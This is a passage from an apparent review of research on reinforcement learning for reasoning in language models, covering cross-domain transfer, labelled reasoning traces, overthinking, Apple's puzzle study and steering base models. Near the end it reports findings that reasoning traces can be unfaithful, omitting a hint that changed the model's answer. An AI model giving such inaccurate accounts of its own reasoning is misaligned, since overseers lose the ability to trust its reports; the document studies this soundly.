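The knowledge-trained model fits less neatly, because it got better at mathematics and worse at the knowledge-intensive questions it was trained on. Hu and colleagues suggest that unstructured reasoning contains structured reasoning as a part. A simpler explanation is that a model with 1.5 billion parameters lacks the facts these questions need. RL can't supply those facts, but it may still improve how the model works through problems in general, which would help with mathematics.

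The starting model matters here too. All three models began as a small Qwen model that had already learned to imitate R1's traces, so they had some version of any general habits those traces contain before the experiment started. Seven of the 18 models in the wider comparison had also learned to imitate R1's traces. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant model, its average score outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points instead of falling. The gain was small but statistically significant, and it is in the direction one would expect if general habits transfer once and add little after that.

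### Everything helps mathematics

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base by GRPO on 5,000 problems from one of four domains at a time and measured the change in all four. The science test was GPQA. The logic problems were "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which some people always tell the truth and others always lie, and the remaining puzzles covered 36 types of task. The table gives the gain in percentage points.

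| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on any domain improved mathematics performance, and training on liar puzzles helped almost as much as training on mathematics problems. Performance on logic and on puzzles improved mainly when the model trained on that same domain. The model solved 98% of the logic test after training on logic, but 30% after training on mathematics.

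The gains in the science column may come mostly from the model answering more often in the required form. GPQA questions have four options, so blind guessing would score 25%. The model started at about 10% and reached only 20% after training on mathematics and 22% after training on logic. A model that scores below the guessing rate is often failing to give a usable answer. Some of the mathematics gains could have the same cause, since a base model has no particular habit of finishing with a clear answer. Small differences in the table also mean little, because the same model's first mathematics score, after one training step, ranged from 36.4% to 41.8% across the four runs.

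The order of training also mattered. In further runs, a model trained on science and then mathematics scored 12.9 points lower in science than a model trained only on science. Training in the reverse order gave a gain of 2.5 points. If science training had taught the model a general way of reasoning, it is hard to see why training on mathematics would undo so much of it.

A team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence had found much the same split a year earlier. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) describes training Qwen2.5 models on GURU, a collection of 92,000 problems in six domains. Gains carried over among mathematics, programming and science. The models improved at logic, simulation tasks and questions about tables only when trained on those tasks directly. Answers got longer in many domains, but longer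 answers were associated with better scores only in some, so length alone does not explain the gains. Training only on difficult mathematics problems made the models better at mathematics but worse at easier tasks in other domains.

Zhoujun Cheng, one of the study's lead researchers, assumes the split arises because "math is heavily pretrained", whereas logic has to be learned through RL on logic (MBZUAI, *What reinforcement learning can teach language models about reasoning*, 2025). On a logic puzzle, the trained models also solved problems that the base models did not solve within the allowed number of attempts. So RL may mostly draw out existing skill in mathematics while teaching something new in logic. Yang and colleagues offer the same explanation for their own results.

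### Games, counterexamples and causes

*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) looked for transfer from training on games. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that could already solve most AIME problems, on 100 text versions of games such as mazes, dungeon crawls and arcade games. Each turn, the model receives a grid of characters and picks an action. The researchers then tested it on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated problems in areas such as algebra, graphs and geometry. For comparison, they trained the same model on 100 mathematics problems or 100 programming problems.

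In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to disprove false statements. They made these statements by taking true theorems and removing one condition from each. For example, a continuous function on a closed, bounded interval always reaches a maximum. Without "closed", this is false, since f(x) = x never reaches a maximum on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1. The model had to give a counterexample like this, and a program checked it. They trained the model first with SFT on a thousand examples and then with RL.

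In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model learns to predict how a computer will respond to an action, such as a command typed into a terminal. The researchers trained it by RL on terminal data only, then asked it to predict responses in software projects, search engines and other tools.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Reasoning Gym | 56.0% | 63.5% | +7.4 |
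| Mathematics | Reasoning Gym | 56.0% | 62.3% | +6.3 |
| Programming | Reasoning Gym | 56.0% | 59.0% | +2.9 |
| Games | Competition mathematics | 78.6% | 78.4% | −0.1 |
| Games | SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 9.6% | 7.2% | −2.4 |
| Counterexamples | GSM8K (word problems) | 83% | 88% | +5 |
| Terminal responses | Responses in software projects | 52.0 | 63.5 | +11.5 |
| Terminal responses | Search results | 20.2 | 32.0 | +11.8 |

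In the Reasoning Gym results, training on games improved the model almost as much as training on mathematics problems. Games and mathematics share few specific tricks, so most of the gain probably came from something that any such training teaches, which may be finishing within the token limit. Before training, 22.6% of the model's answers hit the limit of 32,768 tokens, and after training on games only 6.5% did. If every cut-off answer is counted as wrong, the original model got about 72% of its finished answers right and the game-trained model about 68%. The trained model probably finished more of the hard questions, which could explain the drop, but there is no sign that its reasoning improved. Creus Castanyer and colleagues point out that training on mathematics and programming also made answers finish sooner, so this effect can't explain why the games came out slightly ahead. That lead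 also depended on the token limit, and mathematics training was ahead at the two lowest limits.

The games made no difference on competition mathematics, where the limit was twice as high and the model already scored 79%. By contrast, the much less capable base model in Yang and colleagues' experiment gained 18 points in mathematics from puzzles.

The counterexample results need similar care. The largest gain Zouak and colleagues report (not in the table) is on a set of 500 competition problems, where accuracy rose from 13% to 65%. SFT alone accounted for 42 of those 52 points, and they acknowledge that much of this came from learning to put the answer where the checker expects it. GSM8K is the better test, because the original model already formatted its answers correctly. SFT did not help there, but RL added 5 points. That gain is real, but the transfer is from one kind of mathematics to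 another.

Zouak and colleagues also tested whether the model could still recognise true theorems. After SFT on only false statements, it never did when given the same instructions as in training. Asked about a true theorem on limits of continuous functions, it gave a counterexample that broke one of the theorem's conditions. RL that rewarded only fully successful disproofs raised the rate to 66%, compared with 27% originally. With RL that also gave partial credit for examples meeting some of the conditions, the model found counterexamples just as often but recognised only 33% of true theorems. Under partial credit, a bad example earned more reward than no example, so the model kept trying to disprove everything. How well a skill carries over therefore depends on details of the reward, and the score on the training task may not show whether it has carried over.

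*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) examined the effect of similarity on a smaller scale by training a 4-billion-parameter model separately in each of six negotiation settings and testing it in all six. The two largest gains in an untrained setting were between the two that involve haggling over a price. Training on one raised the score in the other from 0.174 to 0.491, and training on the second raised the score in the first from 0.318 to 0.502. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) adds that training in a domain where a model learns quickly may still do little to improve it in others.

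Causal inference lets researchers vary how far test questions are from training questions. They can ask how common lung disease is among smokers, how common it would be if people were made to smoke, or whether a particular patient would have stayed healthy without smoking. Each is a step further from reading off frequencies. In experiments with Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, RL on one type of question carried over to the other types better than SFT did, but only for some combinations of model size and training question type. Models that could already solve some of the problems got better at summing over unknown quantities, made fewer calculation errors, and improved most on complex questions. Models without that initial ability hardly benefited.

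### How far pre-training explains the pattern

The many-heuristics view predicted that gains would shrink as problems became less like the training problems. This matches the results for law and medicine, for negotiation, and for logic after training on mathematics. But it does not explain why training on liar puzzles improved mathematics by 24 points, since hardly any tricks for solving them also work in algebra. Defenders of the view would have to attribute most of that gain to finishing properly and to writing out steps at all, which is plausible given the science results in the same experiment.

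The general-procedure view predicted gains wherever careful working helps. Logic puzzles are the clearest problem for this view. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a liar, and Bob says that both of them are truthful. If Ann were lying, Bob would be truthful, and then his statement would make Ann truthful too, a contradiction. So Ann is truthful and Bob is the liar. Solving this takes making an assumption, testing it and dropping it if it fails, with no outside knowledge. If training on mathematics taught that as a general procedure, it should have helped here more than almost anywhere. Training on mathematics added 9 points, while training on the puzzles themselves added 77, so the model could evidently learn the method. Size did not help either in the MBZUAI team's experiments, where models of 7 and 32 billion parameters also failed to improve at logic after training on mathematics.

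The results best fit the middle position, that RL mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already has. The pre-training explanation amounts to the same view. The base model's training data included a lot of worked mathematics, so almost any RL could teach the model to use that knowledge better. The data probably included few worked liar puzzles, so for those the model had to learn the steps too.

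The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect. Neither Yang and colleagues nor the MBZUAI team measured how often each domain appeared in the pre-training data, and outsiders can't do so for Qwen models. The best direct support comes from the earlier Carnegie Mellon experiment with small models trained from scratch, in which RL carried a skill to a new setting only if pre-training had included a little of that setting. The leading companies' models don't help, because the companies train them on so many domains that it is unclear what would count as untrained.

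Exposure can't be the whole explanation either. Ordinary text contains a lot of law and medicine, yet training on mathematics added less than three points on the medical test that Huan and colleagues used. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, it lowered scores on the knowledge-intensive tests, which cover both subjects. Perhaps models need exposure to step-by-step solutions rather than to the subject. Or perhaps questions in law and medicine depend so much on facts that using steps better helps little, as the early prompting experiments suggested for most subjects on broad exams.

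There is some evidence from models' internals that part of what RL changes is not tied to a domain. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model on identical data by RL and by SFT, then compared the resulting features (patterns of internal activity that recur across many inputs). SFT quickly added many specialised features, while RL changed less and largely kept the base model's features. Among problems that the RL model solved and the base model did not, they found a small set of features that mattered across different kinds of task. Switching these off made the RL model worse at tasks outside its training, and strengthening them in the base model made it better.

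The features also work in the base model, which further supports the middle position because it suggests that RL strengthens something already there. The experiment does not show that the features correspond to a problem-solving method. A feature that makes a model work step by step before it answers, or finish with a clear answer, would also help across many tasks and pass the same test.

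## 2025 and 2026: what long reasoning traces contain

Scores in new domains show where a reasoning model has improved, but little about how it works through a problem. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, researchers could study the full traces of a strong reasoning model. They found that such models take the same few kinds of steps on very different problems, and that a model can take the right kind of step many times without getting closer to the answer.

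### How researchers label a trace

A trace can run to thousands of words, so researchers cut it into steps, usually at sentence or line breaks, and then label each step by the job it does. The labels differ between studies, but most cover setting a subgoal, deducing something, verifying a result and backtracking (giving up an approach or redoing a step). Some studies also label working backwards from the target. Another language model usually assigns the labels, and people check a sample.

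The trace below is invented to illustrate the method. The task comes from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target. Here the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4, and the target is 32.

| Step | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 is 8 × 4, so I could save the 4 for last. | Working backwards |
| 2 | Then I need to make 8 from 25, 30 and 3. | Subgoal |
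| 3 | 30 − 25 = 5. | Deduction |
| 4 | 5 × 3 = 15. | Deduction |
| 5 | That is not 8. | Verification |
| 6 | Go back to the 5 and add instead. | Backtracking |
| 7 | 5 + 3 = 8, and 8 × 4 = 32. | Deduction |
| 8 | I used each number once and reached 32. | Verification |

Researchers can compare the sequence of labels, read from top to bottom, with the sequences from other traces. They can also draw the trace as a tree, which here splits after step 3, with one branch ending at step 5 and the other leading to the answer. Tools such as LCoT2Tree build these trees automatically and relate their shapes to whether the answer was right.

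The labels have the same weakness as the word counts for R1-Zero. If step 8 had come after an answer of 31, a labelling model might still have classified it as verification. Experiments that change the steps, or change which steps a model has practised, are therefore better evidence than counts.

### Habits a model needs before RL

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, used the game Countdown to find out why RL helps some models much more than others. They trained two 3-billion-parameter base models, one Qwen and one Llama, in the same way. Both started out poor at the game, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate, and verification and backtracking became common in them. Llama rarely did either at any point in training.

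Before any RL, Qwen verified, backtracked, set subgoals and worked backwards more often than Llama. To test whether this caused the gap, Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed these behaviours, fine-tuned Llama on them and repeated the RL. Llama then matched or outperformed Qwen. When Llama was fine-tuned on empty traces, or on placeholder tokens of the same length, it stayed at 30–35% accuracy, so longer answers alone did not help.

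Solutions with wrong answers worked just as well as correct ones, as long as they displayed the behaviours. Llama apparently needed the habit of checking and changing course before RL could teach it to use the habit well. When the examples included all four behaviours, RL made backtracking and verification more frequent, and setting subgoals and working backwards rarer.

These examples were all Countdown puzzles, so the model might have learned only how to behave in Countdown. Gandhi and colleagues therefore gave Llama extra pre-training on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web pages, chosen because they contained the behaviours and rewritten as questions with worked answers. After RL, this version matched Qwen, while a version trained on pages without the behaviours improved little. The behaviours had carried over from general mathematics to a number game. Those domains are closely related,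 and the study covers only two small models, but the result is good evidence that the base model's existing behaviours limit what RL can build on, which fits the middle position.

### The same steps on different problems

In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) labelled 400 of R1's traces, 100 from each of four tasks: mathematics, questions that came with misleading or irrelevant passages, grammatically confusing sentences, and requests for harmful information. In all four tasks, R1 restated the problem, worked towards a provisional answer, reconsidered that answer one or more times, and then committed to one. Restating took about the same amount of text in every task, and most of the difference in length came from the reconsidering.

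Some rounds of reconsidering were long and tried a new approach. Many were short and repeated earlier work, which Marjanović and colleagues call rumination. One problem was to count the ways eight people can sit around a table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas sit together. R1 treated the three as one block, which gives 5! = 120 arrangements, multiplied by the 6 orders within the block, and got the correct answer, 720. It then tried fixing Pierre's seat and got 2 × 120 = 240, which counts only the seatings with Pierre in the middle of the three. R1 detected the conflict and tried to work out which answer was right. It got 240 again in the thirteenth round and a third answer, 480, in the twentieth.

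Solving a problem in two ways and comparing the results is a good general check, and here it correctly revealed an error. But R1 did not work out why the numbers differed, so the check made the trace longer without resolving the discrepancy.

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B with the ordinary assistant built on the same base, on 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science, instruction following and other areas. The reasoning models' traces read much more like a conversation among several people. In a sentence-rewriting task, for example, R1 objected to its own proposal with "Wait, that's not a word." After adjusting for trace length, R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than V3 to pose questions and answer them, and 21 points more likely to switch to another point of view.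 For QwQ the gaps were 46 and 38 points.

Kim and colleagues propose that reasoning models succeed by simulating a debate among different perspectives. The evidence supports a weaker claim, because verification and backtracking often take the form of a question or an objection, so a count of conversational behaviour partly counts those steps. R1 had also learned a conversational style from its fine-tuning examples, but that can't be the full explanation, because in a separate experiment base models became more conversational under RL that rewarded only accuracy and format. Models fine-tuned on dialogues before RL also improved faster than those fine-tuned on monologues, mostly early in training.

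The general-procedure view predicts that the same steps will recur across subjects, and such recurrence counts against the simplest form of the many-heuristics view. But the support is weaker than it looks, because labels such as "verification" are broad enough to fit any careful work. Checking a sum and checking whether a word exists would get the same label, although they need quite different knowledge. A general habit of reconsidering could still rely on narrow rules, which is close to the middle position.

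The set also varies between models. Marjanović and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen3 reasons much like R1, while OpenAI's gpt-oss follows a very different pattern.

### Which sentences change the answer

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured whether a step matters, which labels can't show, by rerunning the model from different points in its own trace. They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. From 1,000 competition problems, they chose ten that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences.

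For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it. They kept only those of the first set in which the model wrote something with a different meaning in that place. If the final answers are distributed differently in the two sets, the sentence made a difference. Suppose that 30% of the continuations without a sentence end in the right answer and 70% in one particular wrong answer, and that with the sentence the shares are 80% and 20%. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

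0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2) ≈ 0.58

A sentence that leaves the shares unchanged scores zero.

Planning sentences and expressions of doubt, including backtracking, had the largest effects, while calculations and recalled facts had smaller ones. When Bogdan and colleagues used a cruder method, interrupting the model after each sentence and making it answer at once, calculations seemed to matter most. The two results are compatible because the model needs the calculation to get the answer, but once it has chosen a plan it will do that calculation sooner or later, so removing one instance changes little.

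They also examined the model's attention heads, the components that let each token draw on earlier text. Some heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly ones that contain planning, expressions of doubt or checks. This concentration seemed stronger in the reasoning model than in its base model, and disabling these heads reduced accuracy more than disabling randomly chosen heads.

In these traces, a few organising sentences did much to determine the order of the steps, which is the point in dispute. The continuations ended differently without them, so they were not filler. The experiment covers only one model and ten mathematics problems, so it can't show whether similar sentences would steer a legal argument. Later experiments tested the role of backtracking more directly by triggering it inside a base model.

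### When more thinking hurts

Accuracy usually rises with test-time compute, but a model can also think too long. Marjanović and colleagues sampled 50 traces from R1 for each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME and sorted each problem's traces by length. On many problems, accuracy rose with length, reached a peak and then fell. Multiplication of medium-sized numbers followed the same pattern. R1 always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits and almost always failed with those of more than twelve, however long it thought.

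Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, examined what happens in traces that go wrong. They sampled 100 traces from Qwen3-8B for each of 60 AIME problems. The model scored each line for how strongly it signalled backtracking. They counted lines above a threshold as backtracks and grouped backtracks that started within 500 words of each other into clusters. The table gives the results for the 2024 problems at a moderate threshold.

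| | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|
| Median length (words) | 5,752 | 14,898 |
| Traces with at least one backtrack | 93–96% | over 99% |
| Typical position of the first backtrack (words) | about 2,000 | about 3,000 |
| Clusters of backtracks per trace | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| Chance that a line in the last twentieth is a backtrack | 4–5% | 21–25% |

Nearly all the correct traces contained a backtrack, and it tended to come earlier than in the wrong ones. An early, isolated repair is therefore normal in a successful answer. Wrong traces were much longer and had more clusters, but both groups had roughly one cluster per 3,000 words. The last row is better evidence because it compares traces at the same relative point. Near the end, correct traces had mostly stopped changing direction, while wrong ones had not. The same difference appeared in 11 other combinations of model and test, though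 it was small on GPQA's science questions.

Late clusters may be more a symptom of failure than a cause. A model that has found a convincing answer has no reason to keep backtracking, and wrong traces come more often from harder problems. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also tried to use the pattern to stop bad traces early. At 2,000 words, their rule stopped 22% of the 2024 traces, and 73.5% of the remaining traces were correct, compared with 73.2% when it stopped none, so the pattern gave almost no information at that point about which traces would fail. Checking at 12,000 words raised the share of correct traces to 79.4%, but discarding every trace longer than 12,000 words raised it to 80.6%.

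Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks on which longer reasoning makes models less accurate. In the simplest task, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as it reasoned for longer. With five distracting statements, R1's accuracy was 70% for its shortest answers to each question and 30% for its longest. The models tried to use every piece of information in the prompt, and sometimes returned to the distractions after considering the simple answer.

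Comparing answers by their natural length has a weakness, since an answer may be long because the model was already going wrong. R1's accuracy fell only in this comparison. Claude Opus 4's accuracy also fell when the researchers asked for more reasoning, so the extra reasoning itself seems to have lowered it. On standard arithmetic tests, including GSM8K, longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy.

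In one version of the task, Gema and colleagues phrased the distractions to resemble famous paradoxes, and OpenAI's o3 did better when there were more of them. They suggest that a single familiar paradox led o3 to treat a trivial question as a hard one, whereas several together no longer looked familiar. If they are right, the wording triggered a learned response that did not fit the question, as the many-heuristics view would predict.

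RL can remove some of the excess. In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) trained a 15-billion-parameter model on five kinds of task, with a penalty for answers that come close to the 16,000-token limit. The full penalty cancels the reward for a correct answer, but for correct answers they multiplied it by the share of attempts that solved the problem. If one attempt in eight succeeds, a very long correct answer loses at most an eighth of its reward. The trained model was more accurate than its starting model on tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming, and its outputs were 30–50% shorter. The starting model had already learned to imitate reasoning traces, and evidently some of the length it learned was unnecessary.

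### Apple's puzzles and the replies

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, the best-known argument that reasoning models lack general methods. They tested models on four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A solution for n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there.

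Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and R1 with DeepSeek-V3, giving both models in each pair the same number of tokens. They found three ranges of difficulty. The models without reasoning did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, while the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond some size, every model scored near zero, and the reasoning models started to write shorter traces even though they had tokens left.

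A program could check every candidate solution in Claude's traces. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the right solution early and went on to explore wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it usually found the right one late. On hard puzzles, it tended to settle on an early mistake. Models that were given the Tower of Hanoi algorithm still failed at about the same puzzle size, so their difficulty was in carrying out the method rather than discovering it.

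The main reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), came within days and lists Claude Opus as having done most of the writing. Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, yet the Apple team had scored models as failing on these puzzles. He also argued that the models stopped writing long lists of moves because of real or perceived output limits. When he asked for a short program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, several models wrote one with very high accuracy, though he ran only a few trials.

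The objection about impossible puzzles is right, but output limits explain much less. Lawsen estimates 10 tokens per move, and the limit was 64,000 tokens. The table shows how many tokens each puzzle size needs. The last column assumes that a model solves the five-disk puzzle 95% of the time and has the same error rate per move on longer solutions.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Expected success from slips alone |
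|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 95% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 66% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 43% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 18% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 0.1% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0% |

The limit only rules out 13 disks or more, and Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed before nine disks. A constant rate of errors would produce a steep decline, but a less steep one than the models showed. The models must therefore have become less reliable as the puzzle grew, or given up.

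Later experiments support the same conclusion. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reran the Tower of Hanoi with a limit of 30,000 tokens. No answer reached the limit, so running out of space was not the main cause of failure. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. It still failed at around eight disks. However, a model that starts in the middle has to work out the next move from the position alone, which may be harder than continuing its own sequence.

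On River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs and a boat for four when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions. These puzzles need only a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, repeated for about 200 crossings with 100 pairs. Gemini struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. It had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, a puzzle with an 11-move solution that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed to solve. Shojaee and colleagues had suspected that Claude failed because such puzzles are rare on the web.

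The puzzles show that reasoning models of early 2025 could state a general method but not always carry it out reliably over many steps. Writing the Tower of Hanoi program is weak evidence of understanding, because the program is a standard textbook exercise. But Gemini's long runs of correct crossings are hard to reconcile with the claim that these models cannot follow a procedure beyond a certain length.

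### What a trace can prove

As Melanie Mitchell warned, a trace may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Suppose a chemistry question includes a note that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the note makes the model switch from B to C, but the trace gives only reasons from chemistry, researchers call the trace unfaithful because it omits something that changed the answer. Shojaee and colleagues cite earlier research that found discrepancies between models' traces and their final answers, including *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2025). RL does little to encourage faithful traces, since the reward usually depends only on the answer and its format.

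In several of the experiments above, what the model wrote did not match what it was doing. R1 would express confidence in a result and then re-examine it several more times, so its statements of confidence are a poor guide to whether it was finished. In the Countdown experiments, Qwen wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" early in training, but later it just tried one combination after another until it reached the target. It was still comparing each result with the target, but someone counting explicit checks would conclude that it had stopped.

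Resampling avoids part of this problem because it measures how a sentence affects the answer without assuming that the sentence is accurate. It can show that an expression of doubt changed the answer, but not that the stated reason for the doubt was the real one.

A trace may also be accurate but incomplete. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models the opening parts of 84,000 traces from 12 stronger open models and let them finish the problems. More accurate models tended to write less helpful traces, though the correlation was moderate (−0.39). The most accurate model, gpt-oss-120b, ranked second to last in how much its traces helped, while the third most accurate, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, ranked first. A likely reason for the tendency is that strong models skip steps they can do in a single pass, so researchers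 have no text to label for those steps.

Roytburg and colleagues left out the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because those companies release only summaries of the reasoning. Most of what researchers know about traces therefore comes from open models, which are usually some months behind the leading ones. In *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026), Luo, Ren and colleagues found that a leading model's hidden reasoning is shorter and more direct than other models' reasoning but contains broadly the same kinds of steps.

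## October 2025 to October 2026: rebuilding the trained model's gain from its base model

Labels show what kinds of step a reasoning model takes, but not whether its base model could have taken the same steps. From October 2025, several groups investigated this by adding a small, known piece of the trained model to its base model and measuring how much of the trained model's advantage this recovered. If a hint about when to check a result closes most of the gap between the two models, the base model must already have been able to do the checking.

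### The recovery rate

The recovery rate compares two gains over the base model, that of the rebuilt model and that of the trained one:

(rebuilt − base) / (trained − base)

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used it on Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained with GRPO on mathematics. (Siyu Zhang is not the Zhang of the Carnegie Mellon study.) They tested on the 120 AIME problems of 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each. The base model got 10.00% of the attempts right, the trained model 19.32%, and a rebuilt model 18.44%. Over the 1,920 attempts, the trained model got 179 more right than the base model and the rebuilt model got 162 more, so the recovery rate is 162 / 179, or about 90.5%.

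The recovery rate depends on the choice of baseline. If the base model is run with a poor prompt, almost any change will seem to recover much of the gain. Chance also affects the rate. The base model's score ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3% over repeated runs, and the 95% confidence interval for the 90.5% recovery rate is 77% to 109%.

### Steering a base model step by step

Venhoff and colleagues, whose conclusion comes closest to the middle position, rebuilt nine reasoning models in this way. Four were Open-Reasoner-Zero models, which another group had trained by RL directly from Qwen2.5 base models. Four were trained by SFT to imitate R1's traces, and one, QwQ-32B, was trained with both RL and SFT.

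To find out what kinds of step a trained model takes, Venhoff and colleagues had it answer about 12,000 exam questions from many subjects. For each of some 430,000 sentences, they recorded the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that a network passes from layer to layer. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these activations. This small network learns a dictionary of patterns and has to rebuild every activation from only a few of them. Interpretability researchers usually allow thousands of patterns, but Venhoff and colleagues allowed between 5 and 15, with at most three active per sentence, so each pattern had to stand for a common kind of sentence. A language model named the patterns from examples, with results such as "Problem Decomposition" and "Case-by-Case Evaluation". A person who named 15 of the patterns without seeing those labels agreed fully or partly with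 the model's names on 14.

They next looked for a way to make the base model take each kind of step. They ran it over the trained model's solutions and noted every position where its most likely token differed from the trained model's. The autoencoder labelled the kind of step at each of these positions. For each kind, they learned a steering vector that makes the trained model's token more likely when added to the base model's activations about a third of the way through its layers. A small extra network set the vector's strength.

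In the finished hybrid, both models read the same text. When they predict the same next token, the hybrid keeps it. When they differ, the autoencoder uses the trained model's activations to pick a kind of step, and the matching vector steers the base model, which then writes the token. The hybrid steered 5–12% of tokens for the RL-trained models. The table gives recovery rates in percent, and the last column covers another 1,000 problems from the MATH collection.

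| Trained model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | More MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | RL | 83.0 | 95.3 | 107.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | RL | 71.3 | 82.7 | 88.3 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | RL | 87.8 | 49.7 | 49.1 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | RL | 93.6 | 59.8 | 49.2 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | SFT | −3.0 | 5.7 | −8.5 |
| R1-Distill 8B | SFT | −3.4 | 1.2 | −5.5 |
| R1-Distill 14B | SFT | 22.2 | 18.3 | 15.4 |
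| R1-Distill 32B | SFT | 31.8 | 14.8 | 12.5 |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 29.1 | 14.3 | 16.3 |

The RL-trained models average about 76%. Venhoff and colleagues give 11% for the others, but that figure includes QwQ-32B, and the four distilled models alone average about 8.5%. They conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already has, while distillation teaches it new steps. They admit that the distilled models' low average could also mean that the vectors failed to capture what those models learned.

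The choice of step mattered. When they steered towards a randomly chosen kind of step, recovery fell from about 77% to 20–28% in the two RL-trained models they tested. Replacing the learned vectors with random directions made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

In one problem, |ax² + bx + c| is at most 1 for every x from 0 to 1, and the task is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c|. The base model alone got it wrong. The hybrid first arrived at 1 and wrote that this looked like an underestimate. It then tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1 and got 17, which is correct, but it never proved that 17 is the maximum.

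That example, in which the hybrid seems to have learned when to check its work or backtrack, was not typical. For the RL-trained models, the hybrid most often triggered steps that calculated, broke the problem down, listed the given data or declared an answer. Neither checking nor backtracking was among the three most frequent kinds of step for any of these models.

### A direction the base model already had

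Earlier work gave some support to the idea that training reuses what is already in the base model. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's traces (the sixth row of the table). They ran the original Llama base model over the reasoning model's traces and averaged its activations 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually about where the preceding sentence begins. They then subtracted the average activation over all the text to get a direction.

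Adding this direction to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. It worked about as well as a direction computed from the reasoning model's own activations, and the two pointed largely the same way. The direction did not simply raise the probability of the word "wait". Adding it to the base model did nothing. Apparently, the base model represents something that tends to come before a change of course, and training connected this to actually changing course.

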